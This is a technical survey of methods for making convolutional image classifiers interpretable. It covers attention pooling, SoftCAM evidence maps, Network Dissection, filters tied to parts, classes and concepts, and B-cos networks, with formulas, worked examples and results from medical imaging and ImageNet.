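An average weights every position equally, which works poorly for a small lesion in a large scan. *LIP* (2019) treats the usual pooling methods as weighted averages that differ only in their weights. If a value $a$ has the weight $e^{\beta a}$, then $\beta = 0$ gives average pooling and a very large $\beta$ gives max pooling. For a window containing 9, 1, 2 and 3, the result is 3.75 when $\beta = 0$ and 8.98 when $\beta = 1$, and it approaches 9 as $\beta$ grows.

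Average pooling, max pooling and strided convolution each make a crude assumption about which values are important. *LAP* (Ghavami Modegh, Salimi and colleagues, 2022) argues that average pooling makes small but informative features fade, and that max pooling slows training because only the position with the largest value in each window receives a correction. A strided convolution weights each value only by its position in the window, so a small shift of the image can change the result. Max pooling also picks the largest value separately for each channel, so it may combine a colour from the top left of the window with a texture from the bottom right.

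Their alternative, Local Attention Pooling, learns the weights. A small module examines all the channels at position $p$ and computes an importance score $V_p$, which in the simplest version lies between 0 and 1. The layer converts the scores in a window to weights $F_p$ and takes the weighted average of the feature vectors $X_p$:

$$F_p = V_p\, e^{-\alpha^2 (V_{\max} - V_p)^2} + \varepsilon, \qquad O = \frac{\sum_p F_p X_p}{\sum_p F_p}.$$

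The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\alpha$ during training. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are almost proportional to the scores, and as $\alpha$ grows the output approaches the feature vector of the highest-scoring position. All channels at a position share one weight, so features from the same position stay together.

In the example with four positions, suppose the module gives the first a score of 0.9 and the others 0.3 each. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\varepsilon$ negligible, the weighted average of the features is (2, 1) instead of (1, 1.5), and A wins. With $\alpha = 2$, it is about (3.2, 0.4). The importance scores therefore help determine the decision.

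Ghavami Modegh and colleagues also trained the scores directly. For chest X-rays from the RSNA pneumonia collection, they required high scores in at least 10% of positions and low scores in at least half when the patient had pneumonia, and low scores throughout when the patient was healthy. They also encouraged successive pooling layers to agree. In a ResNet-18, the resulting maps overlapped experts' boxes around the infection by 36%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, compared with 28% for the best of five post-hoc methods. Without the extra training targets, the overlap was only 26%, so the improvement came largely from those targets and not from weighted pooling alone. In Inception-V3, the best post-hoc method did slightly better, with 33% overlap compared with 32%.

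They tested faithfulness by counting each map as a prediction of pneumonia if any position scored above 0.5. In the ResNet-18, the last map agreed with the network's prediction 96% of the time and the first map 56%. Agreement is weak evidence, because a map can match the network's prediction without having determined it. Their test on ImageNet was better. They kept only the pixels that a map ranked highest, blanked out the rest, and checked whether the network's prediction stayed the same. It did more often with their maps than with those of the post-hoc methods.

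A position can have a high importance score and still contain features that count against the predicted class, so importance is not the same as evidence for a class. Making an evidence map requires multiplying each position's share of the weight by what the linear head computes from the features there. *GCE-MIL* (2026) shows that the distinction matters in models that diagnose disease from microscope slides with attention-weighted pooling. Removing the regions with the highest attention changed the score by 0.033, while removing regions chosen by a method that looks for necessary and sufficient evidence lowered it by 0.176. The second method's regions were still the better explanation when both methods could choose only about 5% of each slide.

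Local Attention Pooling doesn't limit the receptive field either. Ghavami Modegh and colleagues note that in late layers every position's receptive field can contain the same single sign of disease, so the network may mark every position as important. They therefore required low scores in half the picture.

### SoftCAM

If averaging and the linear head can change places, a designer can build the network in the more readable order, with the linear head first. *SoftCAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) removes the global average pooling from an ordinary network and replaces the linear head with a layer of 1 × 1 filters, one for each class. This layer outputs one evidence map per class. The network then averages each map to get the class score and applies the softmax as usual.

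For ResNet-50, this doesn't change the function the network computes. The network computes the right-hand side of the identity instead of the left, with the same weights. Djoumessi and Berens confirmed this in a companion paper, *TTE-CAM* (2026), by moving the weights of trained ResNet-50s into the new layer without further training. Accuracy was unchanged, and the maps were identical to class activation maps. The map had been a separate calculation and was now a step in computing the answer, which is convenient for a hospital that has to audit its software but gave the reader no new information.

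VGG-16 differs because its first dense layer has separate weights for each position, while SoftCAM applies the same weights everywhere and averages at the end. VGG-16 also has ReLUs between its final layers, and applying a ReLU before averaging can give a different result from applying it afterwards. For the values −2 and 2, averaging first gives 0, while applying the ReLU first gives 0 and 2, which average to 1. SoftCAM therefore turns VGG-16 into a new network that needs training, and the companion paper excludes VGG from its direct transfer of weights.

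SoftCAM's real contribution is to constrain the maps during training. It adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j,c} |M_c(i,j)| + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j,c} M_c(i,j)^2.$$

The first penalty, called lasso, pushes every value towards zero with the same force, so weak values tend to vanish. It also discourages positive and negative values that cancel out. The maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, −1, −1) have the same average, but their lasso penalties are 4 and 8. The second penalty, called ridge, grows with the square of each value, so it favours evidence that is spread out. The ridge penalty is 16 for (4, 0, 0, 0) but only 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

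Djoumessi and Berens tested the maps on photographs of the retina (for damage from diabetes), cross-sectional retinal scans known as OCT (for deposits called drusen) and the RSNA chest X-rays. Classification accuracy stayed close to that of the original networks. To score an explanation, they divided the picture into squares of 33 by 33 pixels and took the 15 ranked highest on the map. Precision is the share of those squares that overlapped a clinician's marks. The deletion score summarises the network's remaining confidence as they removed the squares one by one, so a lower score is better. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, along with the best figure in each column from any of five post-hoc methods. "Sparse" means trained with the lasso penalty.

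| Map | Retina: precision | Retina: deletion | OCT: precision | OCT: deletion | X-ray: precision | X-ray: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc figure | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| SoftCAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Sparse SoftCAM | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The OCT result is impressive on both measures, mostly because of the lasso penalty. On the retinal photographs, the sparse maps matched the clinicians' marks best, but all five post-hoc methods had better deletion scores. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that networks may rely on signs that clinicians don't recognise. On the X-rays, removing 15 squares, about 6% of the picture, barely affected the network's confidence, whichever map was used to choose them.

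The second row needs careful reading because, without a penalty, SoftCAM's ResNet-50 computes the same function as an ordinary one. The new order of operations therefore can't explain why its OCT precision was 0.46 and Grad-CAM's was 0.15. The gap must come from a separate training run or from details such as Grad-CAM's removal of negative values.

The choice of penalty also affects what a doctor would see. On the X-rays, 65% of the positive evidence in the sparse maps fell inside the experts' boxes, compared with 44% for the ridge maps. But the ridge maps covered more of the boxes, with a coverage score of 0.32 against 0.18. Each map accounts exactly for its own network's score on the final grid, and the maps differ because the penalties produced different networks.

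Neither penalty narrows the receptive field. SoftCAM's maps are 16 × 16 grids for images 512 pixels wide, and a network could satisfy the lasso penalty by concentrating evidence from a wide area in a few cells. An earlier design from Berens's group avoided this by applying the lasso penalty to a BagNet, so its maps are sparse and each cell depends only on a small patch of the image.

### Where, but not what

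All these maps show where the evidence is, but not what it is. In the evidence map, a cell's value is a sum over all the channels, so a value of 2 may come from one feature that contributes 2, or from one that contributes 5 and another that contributes −3. A bright area on the map of a chest X-ray could reflect inflamed tissue or a tube that doctors inserted because the patient was already ill. If the tube and the inflamed tissue overlap, the map looks the same whichever one the network used.

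Small patches make it easier to guess which features the network used as evidence, but people still have to guess. Brendel and Bethge discovered the anglers' fingers by looking at the patches with the most evidence for "tench". They could not have learned from the map how much of that evidence came from the fingers and how much from the green behind them.

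## Giving each filter one meaning

Splitting an evidence map into one map per channel would help only if the reader knew what each channel responds to. Many filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, so even an exact map of where a filter fires reveals little about what it detected there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network can learn more concepts than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping patterns of activity. This overlap also complicates experiments, because switching off a neuron that encodes several concepts disturbs all of them.

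Researchers who see this as the main obstacle train the network so that each filter in its later layers responds to one object part, class or concept.

### Scoring filters against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised a way to measure how well a filter matches a concept. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter $k$ they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceeded, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the feature maps to the size of the images and marked the region $M_k$ above the threshold. Then they compared it with the region $L_c$ that people had labelled as concept $c$:

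$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

The score (intersection over union) is the shared area divided by the combined area, each summed over the images. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04, and it took the label of the concept with the highest score.

This threshold is low. If both regions cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, since 8/192 is about 0.042. A filter can therefore be labeled "lamp" even when 92% of its strongest responses fall on something else. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, people could interpret 194 of the 256 filters. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those filters, compared with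 91% of the labels that people had written.

Some filters were plainly mixed. In a GoogLeNet trained to recognise scenes, one responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Since each filter keeps only its best label, the count of detectors hides such mixtures. (Researchers still dispute how common they are, and some argued in 2026 that filters were never badly mixed.)

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters are more meaningful than random combinations of them. They used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of the AlexNet layer with random mixtures. With two channels, "dog" and "lamp", a 45-degree rotation gives (dog + lamp)/√2 and (dog − lamp)/√2, which each depend on both concepts. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original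 channels were much closer to human concepts than the random mixtures were. Since accuracy doesn't depend on this closeness, a designer who wants clean filters has reason to train for them explicitly.

### Filters for parts

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) aimed to make each filter in the top layers respond to a single part of a single kind of object, without anyone labeling the parts. They point out that one filter in an ordinary network may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat.

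Their method starts from a set of templates. For a feature map with $n$ rows and $n$ columns there are $n^2$ of them, one for each position $\mu$ where the part might be. The template for $\mu$ has the values

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right),$$

where $\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and $\mu$, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is 4. The template is a peak that slopes down to negative values.

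To classify an image, the network finds the strongest response in the feature map, multiplies the map cell by cell by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. Here is one row of a map with $n = 8$, leaving out the factor $\tau$:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Template | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
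| After the mask | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the 9 is on the cat's head and the 7 is on its leg, later layers receive only the head.

The mask removes stray responses but doesn't train the filter to avoid them. For that, Zhang and colleagues add a loss to each filter. They include one more template, with the value $-\tau$ everywhere, for images that don't contain the part. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps $X$ and the templates $T$, which measures how much a feature map reveals about which template it fits:

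$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_{T,\,x} p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\big[\log p(x|T) - \log p(x)\big], \qquad p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big).$$

The exponential is large when the high values of the map $x$ line up with the peak of the template, and $Z_T$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the paper's settings, all $n^2 + 1$ templates have the same prior probability.

The loss is low only when the feature map shows clearly whether the image belongs to the filter's class and, if it does, where the part is. A filter that responds equally to the head and the leg fits two templates, which raises the loss. Training requires only class labels. The program assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. It then pushes the filter's feature map towards the template centred on the map's peak for images of that class, and towards the all-negative template for other images.

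A filter could meet both requirements by peaking on the head in one photograph and on a leg in the next, so Zhang and colleagues had to check by experiment whether each filter kept to the same part. They modified four older networks and trained them on 37 kinds of animals. They left out ResNets because the shortcuts in those networks tend to mix the patterns of several filters in one feature map. This omission is a serious gap because ResNets are so widely used.

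They measured two things. Part interpretability uses the same 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection. It is the share of images in which a filter's strongest region overlaps its best-matching part with a score above 0.2, averaged over filters. Location instability is the standard deviation, across images, of the distance between the filter's peak and a landmark such as the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. These are the averages for six animals, with a separate network for each animal:

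| Network | Part interpretability: ordinary | Part interpretability: modified | Location instability: ordinary | Location instability: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |

The gains in part interpretability look larger, but Zhang and colleagues calculated them from masked feature maps, so some of the improvement may come from the mask deleting stray responses. Location instability fell by about a third, and it is the fairer test because the mask never moves the peak.

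Most of the modified filters responded to heads. For this test the researchers merged eyes, ears and noses into one "head" region, so a high score means a filter fires somewhere on the head. It could be responding to the ears, the outline or the colour of the fur.

### Filters for classes

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, tie the filters of the last convolutional layer to classes. They add a table of gates, with a number $G_{c,k}$ between 0 and 1 for every class $c$ and filter $k$. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each final feature map by its gate for the image's true class before it classifies. If only filters 1 and 2 have open gates for "plane", the network has to recognise planes from those two alone. The complete loss is

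$$\text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G\rVert_1, g),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $\tilde{y}$ is the prediction without gates and $\tilde{y}^{G}$ is the prediction with them. The last term penalises the sum of all the gates if it exceeds a limit $g$. Every filter must keep a gate of 1 for at least one class, so the penalty can't switch a filter off completely. The program learns the gates along with the weights, and similar classes may share filters.

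The gates need the true label, so they can't be used on new images. The finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one but different weights. In a small ResNet with 64 final filters and ten classes, each class typically had about six filters of its own, and about four were shared among classes.

Liang and colleagues then removed the filters whose gates for "plane" exceeded 0.5, and the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. This is good evidence that the network needs its class-specific filters to make the decision. But explaining the answer "plane" by saying that the plane filters responded is nearly circular, because it doesn't show whether they responded to wings, engines or sky.

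### Fixed channels from start to finish

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) assigns channels to classes before training. Its Feature-Align CNN has 600 final channels for 100 classes, so the first six belong to the first class, the next six to the second, and so on. The score for a class is the mean of its six feature maps over all positions, so no learned weights come between the maps and the scores.

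They also want a channel to keep its meaning from layer to layer. An ordinary convolution mixes all its input channels, so channel 5 in one layer usually has nothing to do with channel 5 in the next. A ResNet's shortcut does carry channel 5 forward, but the correction that the block adds can be large enough to overwhelm it. The damped skip connection limits the correction in layer $L$ by giving it a weight of $1/L$:

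$$X_L = \text{ReLU}\left(\Big(1-\frac{1}{L}\Big)X_{L-1} + \frac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\right).$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying both sides by $L$ shows what the weight achieves:

$$L\,X_L = \text{ReLU}\big((L-1)\,X_{L-1} + \tanh(F(X_{L-1}))\big).$$

After this rescaling, no value can change by more than 1 from one layer to the next. Farvardin and Chapman prove that the limit also holds across max pooling if one pools the earlier map the same way before comparing.

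The limit applies only to the numbers and doesn't fix their meaning. Halfway through a 24-layer network, a rescaled value is at most 12, and the remaining 12 layers can reduce it by 12, enough to erase it. In one example, a photograph of a stork, the average of the stork channels is high over the grass in early layers and fades there only after the ninth layer.

Their other proof concerns Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). With $N$ positions in each feature map, its weights (the average gradients) and its heat map $H_c$ for class $c$ are

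$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad H_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only the places that raise the score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

In the Feature-Align CNN, the gradient of a class's score has the same positive value at every cell in that class's channels and is zero in all other channels. Averaging the last feature maps by class therefore gives the Grad-CAM maps, apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM's ReLU changes nothing because the feature maps contain no negative values. The proof uses only the pooling head, so any network with such a head would have the same property, with or without damped connections. The maps are faithful on the final grid because their averages are the class scores, not because they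 match Grad-CAM, which can mislead in other networks.

Farvardin and Chapman tested the Feature-Align maps by removing a growing share of the pixels and measuring the network's accuracy. They describe removing the most important pixels first, but they interpret the results as if the least important went first. They compared the maps with two perturbation methods, RISE and K-Occlusion, which repeatedly hide parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, the perturbation methods did better and raised accuracy. Between 40% and 60%, the methods were about equal, and beyond 60% the Feature-Align maps did better than K-Occlusion.

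The early gap probably arises because perturbation methods can find pixels that count against the right class, and removing those helps. One test photograph of a shipping crate also showed a rubbish bin, which shifted the network towards the wrong answer. A Feature-Align map can't mark the bin as evidence against "crate", because its values are never negative. If an earlier layer lowers a crate channel to zero because of the bin, the final map has an empty cell there, just as it would if nothing there had looked like a crate. Farvardin and Chapman suggest using the maps of rival classes as negative evidence, but those maps would show only evidence that favours a rival.

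### Axes for concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) ties channels to concepts such as "bed", which needn't be among the classes. This requires example images of each concept, which can come from a separate collection. The method replaces one batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a whitening layer that also removes every correlation between channels.

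A whitened layer stays whitened under any rotation. Bau and colleagues had found fewer concept detectors in a network with batch normalisation, and suspected that it made it easier for training to rotate the channels away from human concepts. Chen and colleagues use the same freedom to rotate them towards concepts. If $\psi(x)$ is the whitened output for image $x$, and $X_j$ contains $n_j$ examples of concept $j$, they look for perpendicular axes $\mathbf{q}_j$ that maximise

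$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j}\mathbf{q}_j^{T}\,\psi(x).$$

Images of beds should have the highest possible values on the "bed" axis. After every 20 batches of ordinary training, the program uses the concept images to update only the rotation.

In a standard ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Concept whitening reduced this to 0.05. Training the standard network to classify the concepts as an extra task left the similarity at about 0.74, so a network can learn to tell concepts apart without giving each its own direction. To test whether the network used the axes, the researchers shuffled the values on one axis among the test images. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made airfields harder to recognise but hardly affected bedrooms.

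### What a label leaves out

Chen and colleagues' own pictures show that an axis labelled "airplane" can respond to other things, which a reader who saw only the label would not suspect. When they whitened the second layer, the images with the highest values on this axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, and a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. In the 16th layer, the top images matched their labels, but a photograph of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than it did in early layers, perhaps because the network used sky to detect aeroplanes.

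A labelled channel can also carry information about other concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a concept whitening network to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is the number 1" and another with "is the number 2". They could predict any of the concepts 1, 2 and 3 from any axis, even though the network met all of Chen and colleagues' purity criteria.

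They give two reasons. First, the purity tests reduce each feature map to a single number, while later layers receive the whole map. Second, removing correlation doesn't make channels independent. For example, if one channel is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first channel completely determines the second. When Mahinpei and colleagues ranked the concepts by their importance to the network's answer, the ranking did not match the concepts' true importance for the task.

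Even a filter with one meaning may not matter much to the decision. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) measures a filter's selectivity by comparing its mean response to the class that activates it most with its mean response to all other classes. The score is the difference between the two means divided by their sum, so a filter that averages 3 for gulls and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in ordinary networks, removing highly selective feature maps does no more damage than removing unselective ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a trained ResNet-50, removing highly selective ones does less damage than removing random ones.

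Removing filters can mislead if several do the same job, so Leavitt and Morcos instead added a training term that rewards or penalises selectivity. They cut the average selectivity of a small ResNet by a factor of 2.5 without affecting its accuracy. An explanation that picks out the few clearly labelled filters may therefore misrepresent how an ordinary network decides. Liang and colleagues' result with planes shows that training can make a network depend on its labelled filters, but clean-looking filters don't prove that dependence, so a designer has to test for it.

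Mixed filters can also be separated after training. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) finds the places where a filter responds most strongly and calculates how much each channel of the previous layer contributed there. It groups places with similar contributions, on the assumption that different concepts reach the filter through different channels. Suppose dogs and violins both activate a filter because it has a weight of 2 for a channel that responds to snouts and a weight of 3 for one that responds to strings. DUNE replaces it with two filters, with weights (2, 0) and (0, 3), and adds their outputs. If no group clearly dominates a channel, DUNE splits that channel's weight equally among the new filters. The sum equals the original filter's output for every image, so the network's predictions don't change.

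Later layers still receive only the total, so a dog and a violin that produce the same total have the same effect through this filter on every class score. The split makes the network easier to read but doesn't make it treat the two differently. Bağcı and colleagues also trace the contributions back only one layer. To find out what the snout channel responds to, a reader would have to repeat the analysis layer by layer back to the pixels.

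## Making the whole network a readable linear map

Tracing a filter back to the pixels one layer at a time is laborious, and class activation maps avoid this work by explaining only the end of the network. According to *B-cos Networks* (2022), Grad-CAM explains just one of the 121 layers in DenseNet-121. Some researchers therefore want an explanation of the entire computation. Ideally, it would assign each pixel value a weight, and the weighted sum of the pixel values would equal the class score.

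### Ordinary networks are already linear, one image at a time

For any single image, an ordinary network already acts as a linear map. A convolution only multiplies and adds. A ReLU multiplies each positive value by 1 and each negative value by 0. Max pooling multiplies the largest value in a window by 1 and the others by 0. The image determines all these ones and zeros, so the network becomes a chain of linear steps, which is equivalent to a single linear step.

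Suppose a network has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score $3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. For the image (2, 1), only the first ReLU lets its value through, so the score is $3x_1 - 3x_2 = 3$. For the image (1, 2), only the second does, and the score is $-2x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$. Each image has its own weights. In general,

$$\mathbf{y}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}(\mathbf{x}),$$

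where $\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{x})$ is the matrix of weights for the image $\mathbf{x}$, with one row per class, and $\mathbf{b}(\mathbf{x})$ collects the effects of the constants, or biases, in the layers. The matrix is simply the gradient of the scores, so it is easy to compute.

A picture of these weights usually looks like noise, because training optimizes the total and many sets of weights give the same total. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) states that the weights of a ReLU network do not in general have an "alignment interpretation", meaning that a large weight need not mark a pattern the network has learned to detect.

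Even a linear classifier can have misleading weights. Suppose the first pixel shows an object plus some background light, and the second shows only the background light. The weights (1, −1) subtract the background and recover the object's brightness exactly, but they give the second pixel as large a weight as the first, although it shows nothing of the object. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites this problem of "distractors" as a reason not to expect a linear classifier's weights to resemble what it detects.

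The pixels also determine which ReLUs let their values through, and the weights alone don't show which ones do. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) attribute the difficulty of interpreting ReLU networks to the highly nonlinear way they select a linear map for each image.

### Units that have to match their input

Their first remedy was the CoDA network, in which each unit computes new weights for every input:

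$$\text{DAU}(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})^{T}\,\mathbf{x}.$$

The matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are learned in training. The function $g$ keeps the length of the weight vector at or below 1, for instance with the squashing function that capsule networks use. Because the length is limited, the output is highest when the weights point in the same direction as the input. The product $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}$ has a low rank, so the unit can't just copy its input and has to store the most common useful patterns. CoDA networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on small images, but they took so long to train that the researchers had no result for the full ImageNet collection. *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) also puts CoDA layers on top of conventional ones, but the explanation then extends only part of the way back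 to the input.

The following year, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele found a simpler unit, which keeps the same weights for every image:

$$\text{B-cos}(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w}) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}^{T}\mathbf{x}\cdot|\cos(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{w}})|^{B-1}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the second factor depends on the cosine similarity between $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and the input. With $B = 1$, the second factor equals 1 and the unit is linear. With $B = 2$, an input of length 1 that points in the same direction as $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ gives an output of 1. If the same input is at 60 degrees to $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, the cosine is 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half of what the linear unit would give.

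Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit can't raise its output by making its weights larger, because its output never exceeds the length of its input. It reaches that limit only when its weights are aligned with the input. A network of these units therefore gives its highest possible score only if every unit's weights are aligned with that unit's input. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and raises the score of the correct class, which turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

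If the object and the background in the example with background light each have a brightness of 1, the image is (2, 1). The subtracting weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.71, −0.71). Their cosine with the image is 0.32, and with $B = 2$ the output is 0.22. Weights that point the same way as the image would give 2.24. Training therefore favours weights that look like the input over weights that cancel part of it. When Böhle and colleagues raised $B$ from 1 to 2.5 in a network for CIFAR-10, pictures of the weights for "horse" and "car" looked more and more like horses and cars, while accuracy fell slightly.

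### Collapsing the layers

For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number. A B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input $\mathbf{a}_l$ by a matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}_l(\mathbf{a}_l)$, whose rows are the units' weight vectors, each scaled by its cosine factor. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives one matrix for the image:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \tilde{\mathbf{W}}_L(\mathbf{a}_L)\cdots\tilde{\mathbf{W}}_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}_{1\to L}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{x}.$$

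Suppose a two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8) feeds two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $B = 2$, their cosine factors are 0.6 and 0.8, so they output 0.36 and 0.64. A final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine factor of 0.99 and outputs 0.722. Scaling each unit's weights by its cosine factor and multiplying them through both layers gives pixel weights of (0.357, 0.635). The pixels contribute 0.357 × 0.6 = 0.214 and 0.635 × 0.8 = 0.508, which add up to the final unit's output.

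The cosine factor already makes the network nonlinear, so it needs no ReLUs. The first B-cos networks also dropped max pooling and batch normalisation. They used pairs of units and passed on only the larger output of each pair, which keeps the network linear for any one image. The extra arithmetic slowed training and use by up to 60%. The 2023 version restored the normalisation layers without their biases and extended the method to vision transformers.

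A pixel's contribution is its exact share of the sum, but the matrix is valid for one image only, so the contribution doesn't show how the output would change if the pixel were different. For a unit with weights (0.71, 0.71) and an image (1, 1), the output is 1.41 and each pixel contributes 0.71. If one pixel changes to 0, the output falls by 0.91, to 0.50, because the cosine falls too.

The network has six channels for red, green, blue and their inverses, $[r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b]$, so that its weights can be drawn in colour. With only three channels, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and can't contribute to any score, so training would favour bright areas. Three channels would also confuse colours, because training aligns only the direction of the weights, not their length. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), and a nearly black (0.001, 0, 0) point in the same direction. With the inverses they become (1, 0, 0,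 0, 1, 1) and (0.001, 0, 0, 0.999, 1, 1), which point in different directions. To recover a colour, the program scales each pair of weights to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.3 for red and 0.1 for its inverse give a red value of 0.75.

The drawings can be very clear, with an animal standing out in its own colours on an empty background. But they include only pixels that raised the score, so they leave out evidence against the class.

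### The grid test

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced a test of such maps with their CoDA networks. They join photographs of different classes into a grid, usually three by three, and compute a map for one of the classes. If $e_c(p)$ is the positive evidence for class $c$ at position $p$, and $I_c$ is the part of the grid that shows class $c$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} e_c(p)}{\sum_{p} e_c(p)}.$$

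A map scores 100% if it places all the evidence for "cab" on the photograph of the cab, and 11% if it spreads the evidence evenly over the nine photographs.

Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids from ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly with high confidence. The table gives percentages for the built-in maps and for Integrated Gradients, a popular post-hoc method that averages the gradient as the image fades in from a blank one.

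| Network | Built-in map of the B-cos network | Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network | Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |

The first two columns of numbers are the fairest comparison because they are for the same network. Grad-CAM also scored well, but its maps are much coarser. The built-in maps did noticeably worse in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design than the others.

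The test assumes that a network's evidence for "cab" comes only from the photograph of the cab. If some of it comes from the photograph next to it, a map that faithfully shows this scores lower. Böhle's thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), describes a stricter scheme that prevents the network from using certain regions, so an explanation that highlights one of them is certainly wrong.

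### Converting trained networks

Training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks. An ordinary network is in effect a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases, and much of the conversion leaves its output unchanged. For the six-channel input, for example, the researchers halve each weight in the first layer and give the inverse channel the negative of that halved weight. They then set $B$ to 2, remove the biases and continue training until the network is accurate again.

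In a ResNet-18, this raised the grid score from 21.4% to 87.6%, about the same as for a B-cos network trained from scratch. With the biases kept, the score was only 47.2%. A bias adds to the class score without belonging to any pixel, so a map of pixel contributions leaves it out. Ten of the twelve converted networks matched the accuracy of training from scratch, and reached it about five times as fast on average. The other two, both large vision transformers, were slightly less accurate. The researchers also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

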